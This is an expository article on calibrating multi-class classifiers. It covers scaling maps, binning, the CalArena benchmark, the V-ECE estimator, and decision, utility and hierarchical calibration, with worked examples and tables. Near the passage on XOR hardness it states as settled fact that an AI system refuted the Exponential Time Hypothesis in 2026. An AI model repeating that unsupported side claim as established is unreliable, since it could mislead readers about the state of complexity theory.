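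Temperature scaling corrects a network that is overconfident or underconfident throughout. With T = 2, for example, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.473, 0.334, 0.193). The method applies the same temperature to every class and never changes their order. Kull and colleagues applied it to a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. Afterwards, a test at the 1 percent level did not reject confidence calibration (p = 0.017) but did reject class-wise calibration (p < 0.0001). The probabilities of one class were too high and those of another too low, which a single temperature cannot correct.

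Vector scaling can correct such biases. If a classifier always gives "person" half the odds it should, setting b to log 2 for that class and 0 for the others repairs the error. But apart from the final division, the new probability of a class depends only on its old probability.

Matrix scaling can use the probability of one class to correct the probability of another. The classifier that swaps people and animals has a Brier score of 0.200, including 0.020 of calibration error. A matrix that exchanges the two classes removes all this error, whereas temperature scaling can lower the score only to 0.195. Matrix scaling still has limits, because the log of the ratio between any two new probabilities must be a linear function of the old log-probabilities.

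Kull and colleagues derived the same formula from a statistical model and called the method Dirichlet calibration. They assume that the predictions for inputs of true class y follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α_1, …, α_k specific to that class, so the density is proportional to v_1^(α_1 − 1) · … · v_k^(α_k − 1). By Bayes' rule, r_y(v) is proportional to this density times the frequency of class y, which is again a product of powers of the predicted probabilities. The map can be useful even if the predictions do not follow Dirichlet distributions.

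The entries of W show which classes the network confuses. For a network that reads house numbers, the fitted map raised the probability of class 2 whenever class 8 had a high probability, and the network then confused the two 26 fewer times.

With 10,100 parameters and perhaps 5,000 calibration images, matrix scaling can easily fit noise. Kull and colleagues therefore penalize the squared off-diagonal entries of W and the squared intercepts b_y, but leave the diagonal unpenalized. The later structured matrix scaling starts with temperature scaling and then penalizes deviations from the result. For k classes and n calibration samples, *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives penalty strengths of k/n for the diagonal entries and intercepts, and k(k − 1)/n for the off-diagonal entries. With 5,000 samples, the off-diagonal penalty is about 0.001 for 3 classes and about 2 for 100 classes.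 The map can use interactions between classes when there is enough data to estimate them, and otherwise stays close to vector scaling. Structured vector scaling omits the off-diagonal entries.

Another approach recalibrates each class separately with a two-class method, then divides the resulting probabilities by their total. These one-versus-rest methods cannot detect errors that depend on two probabilities at once, and the final division can make correct probabilities wrong. Gupta and Ramdas tested histogram binning, which replaces the probabilities in each bin with the observed frequency, with and without this division. The class-wise error was lower without it in all eight combinations of network and dataset. But without the division, the outputs need not sum to 1, as a probability vector must.

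### Binning and its guarantee

Binning can also work on the whole simplex, by dividing it into cells and replacing each prediction with the label proportions of the calibration data in its cell. If the cells do not depend on those data, then for any classifier, the expected L1 distance between the observed and true proportions in a cell with n labels is at most √((k − 1)/n), where k is the number of classes. Guaranteeing an expected error of at most 0.1 with this bound takes 200 labels per cell with 3 classes and 900 with 10. Gupta and Ramdas credit a guarantee of this kind for the full vector to 2021 work by Podkopaev and Ramdas.

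They also report a 2020 result that, for two classes, scaling methods cannot have such guarantees. The fixed-label classifier, for which all inputs with the same prediction have the same label, shows why, for any number of classes. Suppose its predictions never repeat in any sample. Scaling maps normally turn different predictions into different outputs, so all inputs with a given output still have the same label. The output is calibrated only if it gives that label probability 1, but labels observed at other predictions do not reveal which label it is. Binning avoids this problem by pooling many predictions, because a sample can reveal their combined label proportions.

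Binning the full simplex requires either many cells or large ones. Gupta and Ramdas describe a scheme named after the Sierpinski triangle. It creates one cell per class for predictions that give that class a probability above 0.5, and one cell for all other predictions. It then divides each class cell again in the same way. Two rounds give 13 cells for 3 classes and 111 for 10. The scheme never divides the cell for all other predictions, which covers a quarter of the simplex with 3 classes but 98 percent with 10. Gupta and Ramdas expect binning of the full simplex to work reasonably only up to about five classes.

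Large cells can also make a classifier calibrated but less useful. For the six-prediction classifier, one round of the Sierpinski scheme merges each pair of predictions that favour the same class. The three new predictions, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and its reorderings, are strongly calibrated, but the Brier score rises from 0.54 to 0.56 because merging removes 0.02 of calibration error and adds 0.04 of refinement error. A second round separates all six predictions and lowers the score to its optimum of 0.52.

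### How the maps perform with many classes

*CalArena* ranks recalibration methods by how much they improve the Brier score on test data. A recalibration map receives only the prediction, so it cannot reduce the refinement error. If the expected score improves, the calibration error must therefore have fallen. The score gets worse if the map merges predictions that it should have kept apart.

The multi-class part of the benchmark has 520 experiments with classical models on tabular data, 84 with newer tabular models, 20 with image classifiers and 8 with networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each experiment combines one model with one dataset. The table gives the average improvement in Brier score, multiplied by 100. A dash means the method was too slow to run.

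| Method | Classical tabular | Newer tabular | Images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.63 | 0.02 | 5.17 | – |
| Structured vector scaling | 0.52 | 0.02 | 4.80 | 0.33 |
| Vector scaling | 0.50 | 0.00 | 4.83 | 0.00 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.41 | −0.02 | 4.09 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.36 | −0.01 | 0.06 | – |
| Matrix scaling, no penalty | −0.04 | −0.06 | −10.12 | – |
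| One-versus-rest binning, equal counts | −4.39 | −1.81 | −5.10 | −65.06 |

Structured matrix scaling was the best method overall. On the image classifiers, it beat other methods in close to 95 percent of comparisons. Plain matrix scaling uses the same formula but made those classifiers much worse, so the structured version's penalties account for the improvement. The method and the benchmark come from the same team, which is a reason for some caution, though the team published the code and predictions for others to check.

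The newer tabular models left little to correct, and the best average improvement was only 0.0003. For the image classifiers, temperature scaling, which has a single parameter, achieved about four fifths of the improvement of structured matrix scaling. The advantage of treating the classes together grows with the number of classes. On tabular datasets with three classes, structured matrix scaling lost more often than it won against the best one-versus-rest method, which fits a smooth curve for each class. It did better than that method once the comparison included datasets with more classes.

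On ImageNet, full matrix methods would need about a million parameters. Ensemble temperature scaling, which mixes the temperature-scaled prediction with the original one and a uniform forecast, did best, improving the score by 0.0042. Four of the five one-versus-rest methods made the score worse. Binning with equal counts lowered accuracy by 74 percentage points. For each class, it puts a tenth of all images in each of ten bins, but only about one image in a thousand belongs to that class, so even a confident, correct prediction drops to about 0.01. The binned error of the highest probability still improved by 0.028, so that measure can be very misleading.

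*CalArena* reports less favourable results for Dirichlet calibration than Kull and colleagues did. In their tests of six networks on CIFAR-100, Dirichlet calibration gave a lower class-wise error than temperature scaling for five networks, but also a slightly worse logarithmic score for five. Part of the difference may be because they chose the penalty strengths by cross-validation, whereas *CalArena* ran every method with fixed settings.

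The two papers also disagree somewhat about whether to fit maps on probabilities or on logits, the raw outputs that a network converts into probabilities. Kull and colleagues found a small advantage for logits, typically less than 1 percent. *CalArena* found no consistent benefit, and on ImageNet vector scaling did much worse with logits. Adding the same constant to all of an image's logits doesn't change its probabilities, but it does change the result of vector scaling, which multiplies the logits by different factors.

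### From Brier score to L1 error

With the Brier score, the improvement measures the squared calibration error. Berta and colleagues prove that no fixed proper score gives the more common L1 error. The function H of a proper score is concave, so it is smooth at almost every point. Near such a point, the excess loss d shrinks faster than the L1 distance between prediction and truth. For d to match that distance, H would need a kink at every possible prediction.

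Their solution is to use a different score for each prediction v, with a kink exactly at v. For the L1 distance, let H_v(z) = −‖z − v‖₁. The original prediction v then always has a loss of 0, and the improvement from replacing it by m(v) when the label is Y is

Σ_y sign(m_y(v) − v_y) · (e_Y − v)_y.

To avoid overfitting, Berta and colleagues' estimator, V-ECE, uses a recalibration map to choose a weight for each class and separate data to evaluate the weights. For the L1 error, a class has weight 1 if the map raises its probability, −1 if the map lowers it, and 0 if the map leaves it unchanged. These weights form a test function, and the optimal such function yields the average L1 error. For the L2 error, the average Euclidean distance, the weights are (m(v) − v)/‖m(v) − v‖₂, where m(v) is the map's output for the predicted vector v.

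For example, let v = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and suppose the true proportions are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) but the fitted map outputs (0.5, 0.35, 0.15). The weights are −1, 1 and 1. The formula gives −0.8 if the label is class 1 and 1.2 if it is class 2 or 3, so the average is 0.5 × (−0.8) + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.2. This equals the L1 distance between v and the true proportions, even though the map's output is wrong for two classes. The same method works for any convex distance, including one that ignores errors below a chosen tolerance, and all these estimates can use the same fitted map.

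### A lower bound in expectation

V-ECE randomly splits the labelled data into five parts. It fits the map on four of them, calculates the average improvement on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for evaluation. The final estimate is the average of the five results.

The map m is fitted without the labels in the evaluation part, so for a given m, the expected estimate is the true improvement from m. This cannot exceed the improvement from the best map r, which is the calibration error. The estimate is therefore on average no larger than the true error, however poor the map is, though any single estimate can be too high by chance. If the estimate is negative, Berta and colleagues report zero. This brings the individual estimate closer to the true error but can raise the average above it, by at most the estimate's standard deviation.

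No unbiased estimator of calibration error exists. Suppose a two-class classifier always outputs (0.5, 0.5) and the true probability of class 1 is θ. The expected value of any estimator based on n labels is a polynomial in θ, but the calibration error for class 1 is |θ − 0.5|, which is not a polynomial because it has a kink at 0.5.

Every map gives a lower bound, so a better map gives a tighter one. Berta and colleagues start with temperature scaling and add gradient-boosted decision trees, which are small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. They compared this combination with three scaling methods on 150 multi-class classifiers with real labels, ranking the methods by the size of their estimates. The combination had an average rank of 2.0, compared with 2.4 to 2.5 for structured matrix scaling, and took about 2.6 seconds per 1,000 samples on a laptop.

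### A benchmark with a known error

To measure the estimators' accuracy, Berta and colleagues needed classifiers whose calibration function they knew. They took the predictions of 168 tabular classifiers, eight for each of 21 datasets with 3 to 26 classes. For each classifier, they fitted TabICLv2, a pretrained model for tabular data, to as many as 10,000 predictions with their real labels. They treated the fitted function as the true calibration function r and drew new labels from it for a separate set of 915 to 10,177 predictions, so they could compute the true error exactly. Its median was 0.057 for the L1 distance. They drew the labels three times for each classifier and ran every estimator on each draw.

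| | V-ECE | Kernel-density estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Share of draws with an estimate above the true error | 5 to 10% | 99% |

V-ECE was the most accurate of the five estimators for the L1, L2 and squared errors. It recovered a median of 72 percent of the L1 error, 71 percent of the L2 error and 30 percent of the squared error. The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures, which lead to the same conclusions. There, V-ECE recovered 70 percent of the L1 error and 34 percent of the squared error, and it overestimated on at most 2 percent of draws, compared with 98 percent for the kernel estimator.

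The comparison with earlier methods is narrow, since three of the four alternatives to V-ECE were versions of it with other maps. The fourth was the kernel-density estimator of Popordanoska and colleagues. It used the maximum-likelihood bandwidth, which is often much too small, so a better choice would probably have reduced the overestimation. But the bandwidth is only part of the problem, because the overestimation disappeared when Berta and colleagues used the same kernel regression as the map in V-ECE. The median estimate then fell to half the true L1 error. Noise in the estimate of r inflates the original estimator but can only lower V-ECE's expected result.

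V-ECE recovers much more of the L1 error than of the squared error because the L1 estimate depends only on the direction the map moves each probability. If the map moves every wrong probability in the right direction, the expected estimate is exact, whatever the size of the correction. A move in the wrong direction lowers the expected estimate by twice the error in that probability. Such moves are most likely where the error is small, because large errors are easier to detect, so they tend to have little effect on the estimate.

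The squared estimate also depends on the size of the correction. Its expected shortfall is the average of ‖m(g(X)) − r(g(X))‖², the squared error that remains after recalibration. In the example with true proportions (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the map recovers the full L1 error of 0.2 but only 0.015 of the squared error of 0.02. A map that corrected only one sixth of every error would still recover all of the L1 error, but only 31 percent of the squared error. Noise in the map also lowers the squared estimate. If the classifier is nearly calibrated, this noise can easily exceed the error the map is meant to correct, and the estimate then falls to zero.

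All these percentages depend on the function that TabICLv2 produced. Berta and colleagues point out that it contains estimation noise, which may make the supposed truth rougher than the real calibration function and harder to recover. But the benchmark can contain only patterns that a flexible model learned from at most 10,000 examples, and these may be relatively easy for other flexible models to learn again. Irregular errors, such as those of the fixed-label classifier, would not appear in it. The benchmark also contains no image classifiers and no problem with more than 26 classes, so the median of 72 percent may not hold for a network with 1,000 classes.

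### What a near-zero estimate means

An estimate well above zero, relative to its standard error, is good evidence of miscalibration, because the map improved predictions on data it was not fitted to. An estimate near zero shows only that this recalibrator did not measurably improve predictions in this sample. The classifier may be calibrated, or correcting its errors may require a different family of maps or more data.

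The six-prediction classifier has an L1 error of 0.2, but no map based on log-probabilities can improve its logarithmic score. Starting from the map that changes nothing, a small increase in the matrix entry W_ij changes the average score at the rate

E[(g_i(X) − r_i(g(X))) · log g_j(X)].

This is zero for every pair of classes, because any two predictions that give class j the same probability have opposite residuals. Changing the intercepts does not help either, since the average prediction is correct. The logarithmic score is convex in W and b, so a large change cannot help if no small one does. Temperature, vector and matrix scaling fitted on unlimited data would therefore leave the predictions unchanged, and V-ECE would be zero with any of these maps. One-versus-rest methods would also fail, because each probability is correct on its own.

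Decision trees can find these errors. Splitting the predictions by one probability does not help, but splitting them again by a second isolates each of the six vectors. For the fixed-label classifier with 10¹² vectors, even trees cannot find the error until predictions start to repeat. The label of a new vector is independent of all the labels used to fit the map, so the expected estimate is zero for every map, although the true L1 error is 1.96.

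Trying several recalibrators gives a more thorough check than using one. However, reporting the largest of their estimates would reintroduce an upward bias, because which estimate is largest depends partly on chance. A user can avoid this by choosing the recalibrator on one half of the data and calculating the estimate on the other.

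## Weaker conditions chosen for what users do

The fixed-label classifier has almost the largest possible L1 error, and no recalibrator can reduce that error until predictions repeat. Yet many users would never notice it. Someone who chooses between two actions splits the 10¹² prediction vectors into two huge groups, and within each group the fixed labels average out to nearly the predicted proportions. The average loss this user calculates from the predictions is therefore almost exactly right.

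Confidence, top-label and class-wise calibration weaken strong calibration by discarding most of the predicted probability vector. An alternative is to keep the whole vector but test it only for patterns that matter to a certain kind of user. This restricts the family W of test functions w to those that describe payoffs and decisions.

### Users with few actions

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed decision calibration for users who choose between at most K actions. Each user has a table of losses ℓ(a, y) for action a and label y, and takes the action with the lowest expected loss under the prediction. A classifier is decision calibrated if

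E[Σ_y g_y(X) ℓ(δ(g(X)), y)] = E[ℓ(δ(g(X)), Y)]

for every loss table ℓ with K actions and every decision rule δ that is optimal for some such table. The left side is the average loss that a user calculates from the predictions, and the right side is the average loss they actually suffer.

The rule δ need not be the best one for ℓ, so users can also correctly calculate what they would lose by following somebody else's rule. The calculated loss of a user's own rule is no higher than that of the other rule. Both calculations are correct, so the actual loss of the user's own rule is no higher either, which gives the user a reason to trust it. For two classes, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, call the guarantee of correctly calculated losses "no surprises" and the guarantee that the other rule would not do better "no regrets".

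Decision calibration can also be stated without losses. A decision rule divides the simplex into regions, one for each action, and decision calibration requires the average prediction in each region to equal the label proportions there. The regions have flat boundaries because expected loss is a linear function of the prediction. With the braking losses used earlier, for example, the vehicle brakes hard when 18 times the probability of a person exceeds 9 times that of an empty road plus 7 times that of an animal. The boundary of this region is a straight line across the triangle of predictions.

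Without a limit on K, decision calibration is equivalent to strong calibration. Zhao and colleagues also show that confidence calibration is the special case of decision calibration for a very narrow group of users, those who either name a class or abstain at a fixed loss.

For a single loss table with K actions, a decision-calibrated classifier can be made strongly calibrated without changing the actions it leads to. The method groups predictions that favour the same action and replaces each prediction with its group's average. The new classifier has at most K different outputs, each of which matches the label proportions in its group, so it is strongly calibrated. The actions stay the same because the average of predictions that favour an action also favours that action. Users with different loss tables need different versions, but they can all derive them from the same decision-calibrated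 classifier.

Checking the condition takes a number of samples polynomial in K, in the number of classes k, and in 1/ε, where ε is the tolerance. The exponential lower bound does not apply because flat boundaries are too inflexible to separate exponentially many vectors by label. With 100 classes, the simplex has 99 dimensions, where flat boundaries can split at most 100 points in every possible way, so they cannot pick out, from 10¹² vectors, those whose fixed label is class 1.

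The error that Zhao and colleagues allow can grow with the number of classes. They set it at ε times the Euclidean length of the loss table's longest row, where a row lists one action's losses for all classes. With 1,000 classes and losses between −1 and 1, that length can reach 31.6, so even with ε = 0.01 a user could misjudge their average loss by up to 0.32.

A classifier can also pass for users with few actions and fail for users with more. The six-prediction classifier that passes every check on single probabilities has errors that alternate in direction around the triangle. A user with two actions divides the triangle with a straight line, which leaves at most one uncancelled error on each side, so the decision calibration error is only 0.047. A user with six actions can give each prediction its own region, which raises the error to 0.141. With a tolerance of 0.05, the classifier would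 pass for two actions but fail for six.

Zhao and colleagues recalibrate a classifier by repeatedly searching for the division of its predictions into K regions with the largest error, then shifting the predictions in each region by the average residual there. In theory, this ends after a number of rounds proportional to K/ε² and does not increase the squared loss. They tested it on HAM10000, a dataset of skin lesions in seven categories, using a DenseNet with about 90 percent accuracy. For a hospital choosing between treatment and no treatment, the actual loss was generally much larger than the calculated loss before recalibration and almost equal to it afterwards.

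They also drew 500 random loss tables with three actions. The gap between calculated and actual loss shrank within about five rounds to less than Dirichlet calibration achieved, and accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 40,000 images for recalibration, the method still reduced the gap, but by less and with more overfitting. These results are encouraging for typical users, but they cannot establish decision calibration, because the largest gap among 500 random tables may be far smaller than the largest gap among all possible tables.

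### Searching for the worst user

Finding an error can be impractical even when the sample is large enough to reveal it. With two actions, the search is for the flat boundary that best separates inputs with positive residuals from inputs with negative ones. This problem is called agnostic learning of halfspaces, where "agnostic" means that no boundary has to separate the two groups perfectly.

Gopalan and colleagues prove that auditing a classifier is as hard as this learning problem. An auditor must find a pattern in the residuals of any classifier whose error exceeds the tolerance. Suppose someone has points x in the simplex, each marked z = 1 or z = −1, and wants a boundary that separates the marks. They can turn each point into a prediction

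v = (x + e_1 + e_2)/3,

where e_1 and e_2 are the one-hot labels of classes 1 and 2, and draw its label from the probabilities v + z(e_1 − e_2)/3. The prediction then gives class 1 too little probability where z = 1 and too much where z = −1. Any pattern that an auditor finds in the residuals helps predict the marks, so a fast auditor would also be a fast learner.

It follows that no auditor for decision calibration runs in time polynomial in k, even for two actions and errors close to 1/3, provided that a problem about XOR constraints is hard. An XOR constraint fixes the product of t variables, each of which is 1 or −1. In a random collection with many more constraints than variables, there is almost never an assignment that satisfies much more than half of the constraints. The problem is to reject nearly all such random collections while accepting every collection in which some assignment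 satisfies almost all the constraints. Gaussian elimination would quickly find an assignment that satisfied every constraint, but it fails when a small share of the constraints are violated. The hardness assumption is that no algorithm solves the problem in time polynomial in the number of constraints, when that number grows with t at a specified rate.

The hardness of auditing decision calibration is still conditional, because nobody has proved the assumption about random XOR constraints that it relies on. That assumption is different from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, and Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not by itself yield a polynomial-time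 method for random XOR constraints.

Zhao and colleagues had avoided the search by replacing the sharp boundaries with gradual ones, which a computer can adjust step by step. This works as a heuristic, but it can miss errors. The hardness result makes it unlikely that anyone can rule this out for every classifier.

### Probabilities for every set of classes

The sharp boundary makes auditing hard because moving a prediction slightly can change the action. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* therefore defines projected smooth calibration, which uses only gradual weights. For each class y, the test function has the form

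w_y(v) = φ_y(a_y · v),

where the vector a_y has entries between −1 and 1, and φ_y takes values between −1 and 1 and changes no faster than its argument. The function first projects the prediction onto a single number and then reacts smoothly to it. The projected smooth calibration error is the largest expected product of such a function with the residual e_Y − g(X).

If a_y is 1 for every class in some set S and 0 elsewhere, the projection is the predicted probability of S. A small error therefore ensures that the predicted probability of every set of classes is close, on average, to a perfectly calibrated forecast for that set. Subset calibration requires these probabilities to be exactly calibrated. There are 2ᵏ sets, so checking them one by one would take time exponential in k.

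Gopalan and colleagues audit all the sets together in time k^(O(1/α)) for a tolerance of α. A polynomial of degree proportional to 1/α can approximate any of the smooth functions φ_y, so it is enough to search among polynomials. A kernel makes this search simple. For each class, the auditor adds up the residuals of all n inputs, weighted by how similar their predictions are to v:

w_y(v) ∝ Σ_i (e_{y_i} − g(x_i))_y K(g(x_i), v), with K(u, v) = 1 + u·v + … + (u·v)^d.

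The result is a test function that exposes the error if there is one, and the developer can use it to correct the predictions without increasing the squared loss.

The number of steps is polynomial in the number of classes k, but the exponent, O(1/α), grows as the tolerance α shrinks. The theorem doesn't specify the constant in the exponent. If it were 1, a tolerance of 0.1 would take on the order of 10¹⁰ steps for 10 classes and 10³⁰ for 1,000. The requirement is much smaller if users only need sets of at most m classes. The number of samples then grows like k · m^(O(1/α)), which is about a million for pairs among 1,000 classes with the same constant and tolerance.

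A much better exponent is unlikely, because under a version of the XOR assumption with longer constraints, no algorithm can do the audit in time k^(O(log^0.99(1/α))). Fixing the shape of φ_y to a sigmoid, a particular S-shaped curve, lowers the running time to k^(O(log(1/α))) for a given steepness, but gives up the guarantee for sets of classes. Full smooth calibration, which requires smoothness without the projection, again needs exponentially many samples.

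An older relaxation uses polynomials directly as weights. In *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, Gopalan and colleagues showed that, for any fixed degree, the number of samples needed grows at most polynomially with the number of classes. Weights of degree two or less miss the six-prediction classifier's miscalibration completely, giving an error of exactly zero. Cubic weights detect it, but the measured error is only 0.001 when the absolute values of each polynomial's coefficients sum to at most 1.

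Projected smooth calibration does better on this example but is still lenient. The projection g_1(X) − g_2(X) gives an error of 0.027, and no choice of smooth weights can raise it above 0.04. The classifier would therefore pass with α = 0.05, even though its average L1 error is 0.2. The guarantee also applies to each set of classes separately, so the calibrated forecasts close to the sums for different sets need not come from a single calibrated classifier.

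### One stated payoff

A developer who knows the users' payoffs can avoid both the exponential sample and the difficult search. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, start from a utility u(v, y) between −1 and 1, which is what the user gains when the prediction is v and the label is y. The utility already includes any action that the user takes. From the prediction, the user expects

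û(v) = Σ_y v_y u(v, y).

The utility calibration error is the largest value, over all intervals I, of

|E[(u(g(X), Y) − û(g(X))) 1{û(g(X)) ∈ I}]|.

This compares the utility users expected with the utility they got, across all inputs whose expected utility lies in some range. It weights the gap by how often inputs fall in that range.

The four-prediction classifier for cats, dogs, cars and trucks is class-wise calibrated, but its probability of an animal is always wrong by 0.2. Suppose a user gains 1 for an animal and 0 otherwise. The interval around 0.6 contains half the inputs, and all of them have the same error, so the utility calibration error is 0.1. With smooth weights, the error for the same forecast is only 0.02, because the errors change sign between neighbouring forecasts. For the six-prediction classifier and a bet that gains 1 for class 1 and loses 1 for class 2, the utility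 calibration error is 0.067.

The calculation sorts the inputs by expected utility, keeps a running total of the gaps between actual and expected utility, and takes the difference between the highest and lowest totals. This takes about n log n steps for n inputs. The estimate is typically within order 1/√n of the true value, regardless of the number of classes.

Hegazy and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, suppose the user acts only when the expected utility exceeds a threshold, and the loss from a wrong choice is the distance between the actual utility and the threshold. Then adjusting the expected utility with any increasing function reduces the average loss by at most twice the utility calibration error. Second, the expected utility is on average within √(8E) + E of a perfectly calibrated forecast of the utility, where E is the utility calibration error. The second bound is weak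 in practice, since an error of 0.022 guarantees only that the average distance is at most 0.44, on a scale from −1 to 1.

In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan and colleagues consider how much a user could gain by correcting two-class predictions before acting on them. No finite sample is enough to estimate this gain if every correction is allowed, or even if the corrections must be smooth. A smooth correction can move slightly above and below a decision threshold to reverse the decision for any chosen set of predictions, so it can fit the labels in any sample. An increasing correction crosses each threshold at most once, so the gain can be estimated if only increasing corrections are allowed.

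A classifier can have zero utility calibration error and still lead its user to a bad decision. Suppose a doctor can refer a patient, with a fixed loss of 0.3, or send the patient home, with a loss of 1 if the patient is ill. The classifier gives everyone a 50 percent chance of illness, but the true rate is 10 percent. The doctor therefore refers everyone. The expected and actual losses are both 0.3, so the utility calibration error is zero, but sending everyone home would have given an average loss of only 0.1. Decision calibration for two actions rules this out because it also checks the loss of the rejected action. Hegazy and colleagues state that their aim is a reliable estimate of utility, not an optimal decision.

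A developer can test a whole set of payoffs by taking the largest error among them, which is straightforward for a short list. For an infinite set, such as all payoffs that assign each class a fixed value, a number of samples roughly proportional to k is enough to estimate the error accurately for every payoff at once. Any user can then look up the error for their own payoff. Hegazy and colleagues argue that finding the worst payoff is computationally hard, based on results by Gopalan and colleagues that depend on the XOR assumption. They suggest instead drawing many payoffs at random and plotting the distribution of errors.

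They tested this on a vision transformer for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The utility calibration error in the table is the largest error across payoffs that depend on whether the label is a particular class, or on whether it is among the K most probable classes, for any K. "Patching" repeatedly finds the payoff and interval with the largest error and corrects the predictions there.

| Recalibration method | Brier score | Binned error, top class | Utility calibration error |
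|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225 | 0.095 | 0.124 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.216 | 0.021 | 0.045 |
| Vector scaling | 0.227 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.228 | 0.032 | 0.054 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.213 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| Patching | 0.216 | 0.011 | 0.022 |

Patching had an advantage because it corrected exactly the errors that the last column measures. Vector scaling did worse than temperature scaling on the top class but better on utility. Contrary to the paper's text, vector scaling and isotonic regression made the Brier score slightly worse. With 1,500 random payoffs of each kind, vector scaling was the best method for payoffs that depend on the label's rank in the prediction and the worst for payoffs that give each class a fixed value. Recalibrating for one group of users may therefore do little for another.

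### Errors at different levels of a hierarchy

Many sets of classes form a tree. For example, a medical classifier might first separate groups of diseases and then levels of severity. *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions*, published in September 2026, points out that errors at different branches can cancel each other out in the utility.

Suppose the classes are cat, dog, car and truck, and the classifier always predicts a probability of 0.25 for each. The true proportions are 0.25, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.125. A user who gains 1 for a cat and 0 otherwise expects an average gain of 0.25 and gets 0.25, so there is no utility calibration error. Now suppose the user learns the label in two steps, first whether it is an animal and then which class it is. The predicted probability of an animal is 0.5, and the predicted probability that an animal is a cat is also 0.5. Animals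 actually occur 75 percent of the time, so the first step raises the user's average expected gain by 0.125, to 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. But only a third of the animals are cats, so the second step lowers it by 0.75 × (1/2 − 1/3) = 0.125.

The paper proves that the gap between actual and expected utility splits exactly into such contributions, one for each branching point. The hierarchical utility calibration error is the largest average contribution over all branching points, utilities and intervals of expected utility, and optionally over subgroups of inputs. It is zero under strong calibration. The ordinary utility calibration error for one utility is at most the hierarchical error times the number of branching points that affect that utility.

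In the example, the two errors do not harm the user who cares only about cats. The hierarchical check is useful when someone acts on the upper level alone, or when an engineer needs to know which branch to repair. Its result also depends on the tree, because a tree that first separated cats from everything else would have had no error for this user at any branch.

For a fixed list of utilities and subgroups, the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of combinations of utility, subgroup and branching point, but the constants are large. With 10,000 samples and 100 combinations, the theorem guarantees, with 95 percent confidence, only that the error is at most 0.24. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.03 would take about 630,000 samples, though the actual estimates are probably much better than this worst-case bound.

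The paper's method, HUC-Boost, corrects the probabilities at one branching point at a time. In theory, each update lowers the logarithmic loss, and the procedure takes at most about 2L/ε² updates, where L is the initial loss. In a simulation with eight classes, a method that corrected only the total utility left errors at individual branches, while HUC-Boost removed errors in both the total utility and the individual branches as the sample grew.

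The difference was much smaller on real images. The researchers classified photographs of 30 species from the iNaturalist dataset, using six base models and five random splits. HUC-Boost reduced the average hierarchical error from 0.125 to 0.034, while correcting only the total utility reduced it to 0.036. Temperature scaling followed by HUC-Boost reached 0.029. In one case, applying HUC-Boost after vector scaling lowered accuracy from 0.489 to 0.478. Cancellation between branches can happen, but the iNaturalist results give little evidence that it is a common problem in practice.

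### What recent evaluations measure

Most evaluations use none of these conditions. *CalArena* describes the binned expected calibration error as the most common measure of miscalibration in 2026 and finds no consensus on how to evaluate calibration. Multi-class evaluations usually compute that error only for the highest predicted probability. The benchmark's own ranking uses improvement in the Brier score, which is closer to strong calibration because it reflects errors anywhere in the probability vector.

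*CalArena* also includes five experiments that add up the probabilities of the six animal classes in CIFAR-10 and compare "animal" with "machine". They test one useful way, out of 511, to divide the ten classes into two groups.

Some researchers estimate the calibration error of the whole probability vector, as Berta and colleagues did for tabular classifiers in 2026. Zhou and colleagues did not attempt this for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Hegazy and colleagues reported the Brier score and binned top-class and class-wise errors alongside their utility measure.

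Evaluations of language models tend to be narrower. Melo and colleagues (2026) and Dey and colleagues (2026) used one confidence score for each answer, which reduces the problem to two classes, correct and incorrect. A good result doesn't show how the model divides the remaining probability among wrong answers, or whether its confidence is right for each kind of answer. Reports that a language model is "well calibrated" usually have evidence for confidence calibration at most.

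### Whether a weaker condition is enough

The best argument for a condition weaker than strong calibration is that most users choose among only a few actions. A hospital may have three treatments even if its classifier distinguishes hundreds of diseases, and for any fixed loss table with three actions, decision calibration is as good as strong calibration. Requiring more would use data on differences between predictions that never change what anyone does. Verifying strong calibration for many classes also takes an unmanageably large sample without further assumptions, so a weaker guarantee that a developer can check may be more useful.

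Calibration for a few actions can also be enough for users who choose among many. A user who makes ten separate yes-or-no decisions has 1,024 combinations to choose from, but if the losses from the decisions add up, calibration for two actions is enough, because the average total loss is the sum of the average losses. The user needs calibration for all the combinations only when the decisions interact, for instance because two drugs are dangerous together.

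The objection to these conditions is that developers rarely know all the uses in advance. Utility calibration covers only the payoffs on a list, and the hierarchical version also requires the tree to be fixed before the analysis. For the vehicle's classifier that swaps people and animals, a developer who listed only the question "is the road empty?" would find no error, but adding "is there a person?" would reveal an error of 0.05. The error is in the lower probabilities, which a user interested in the most likely class would not check, and a later user might discover it only after relying on them. Decision calibration handles new payoffs much better, but a guarantee for three treatments does not cover a hospital that adds a fourth.

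All these guarantees, including strong calibration, are about averages over a population. Zhao and colleagues stress that a clinic may rely on its average loss but cannot promise an individual patient that their expected loss is low.

The weaker conditions are good substitutes for strong calibration when the developer can describe the users, but poor ones when the predictions will be widely shared. A developer with a short list of payoffs has little reason not to report utility calibration, since it takes seconds to compute and needs no bins. For a general-purpose classifier, the same measurement would cover only the users whose payoffs the developer included.

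| Use of the predictions | Condition | Samples | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the top class or abstain | Confidence calibration | Order 1/ε² with the interval measure, for any k | About n log n |
| One known payoff | Utility calibration | Order 1/ε², for any k | About n log n |
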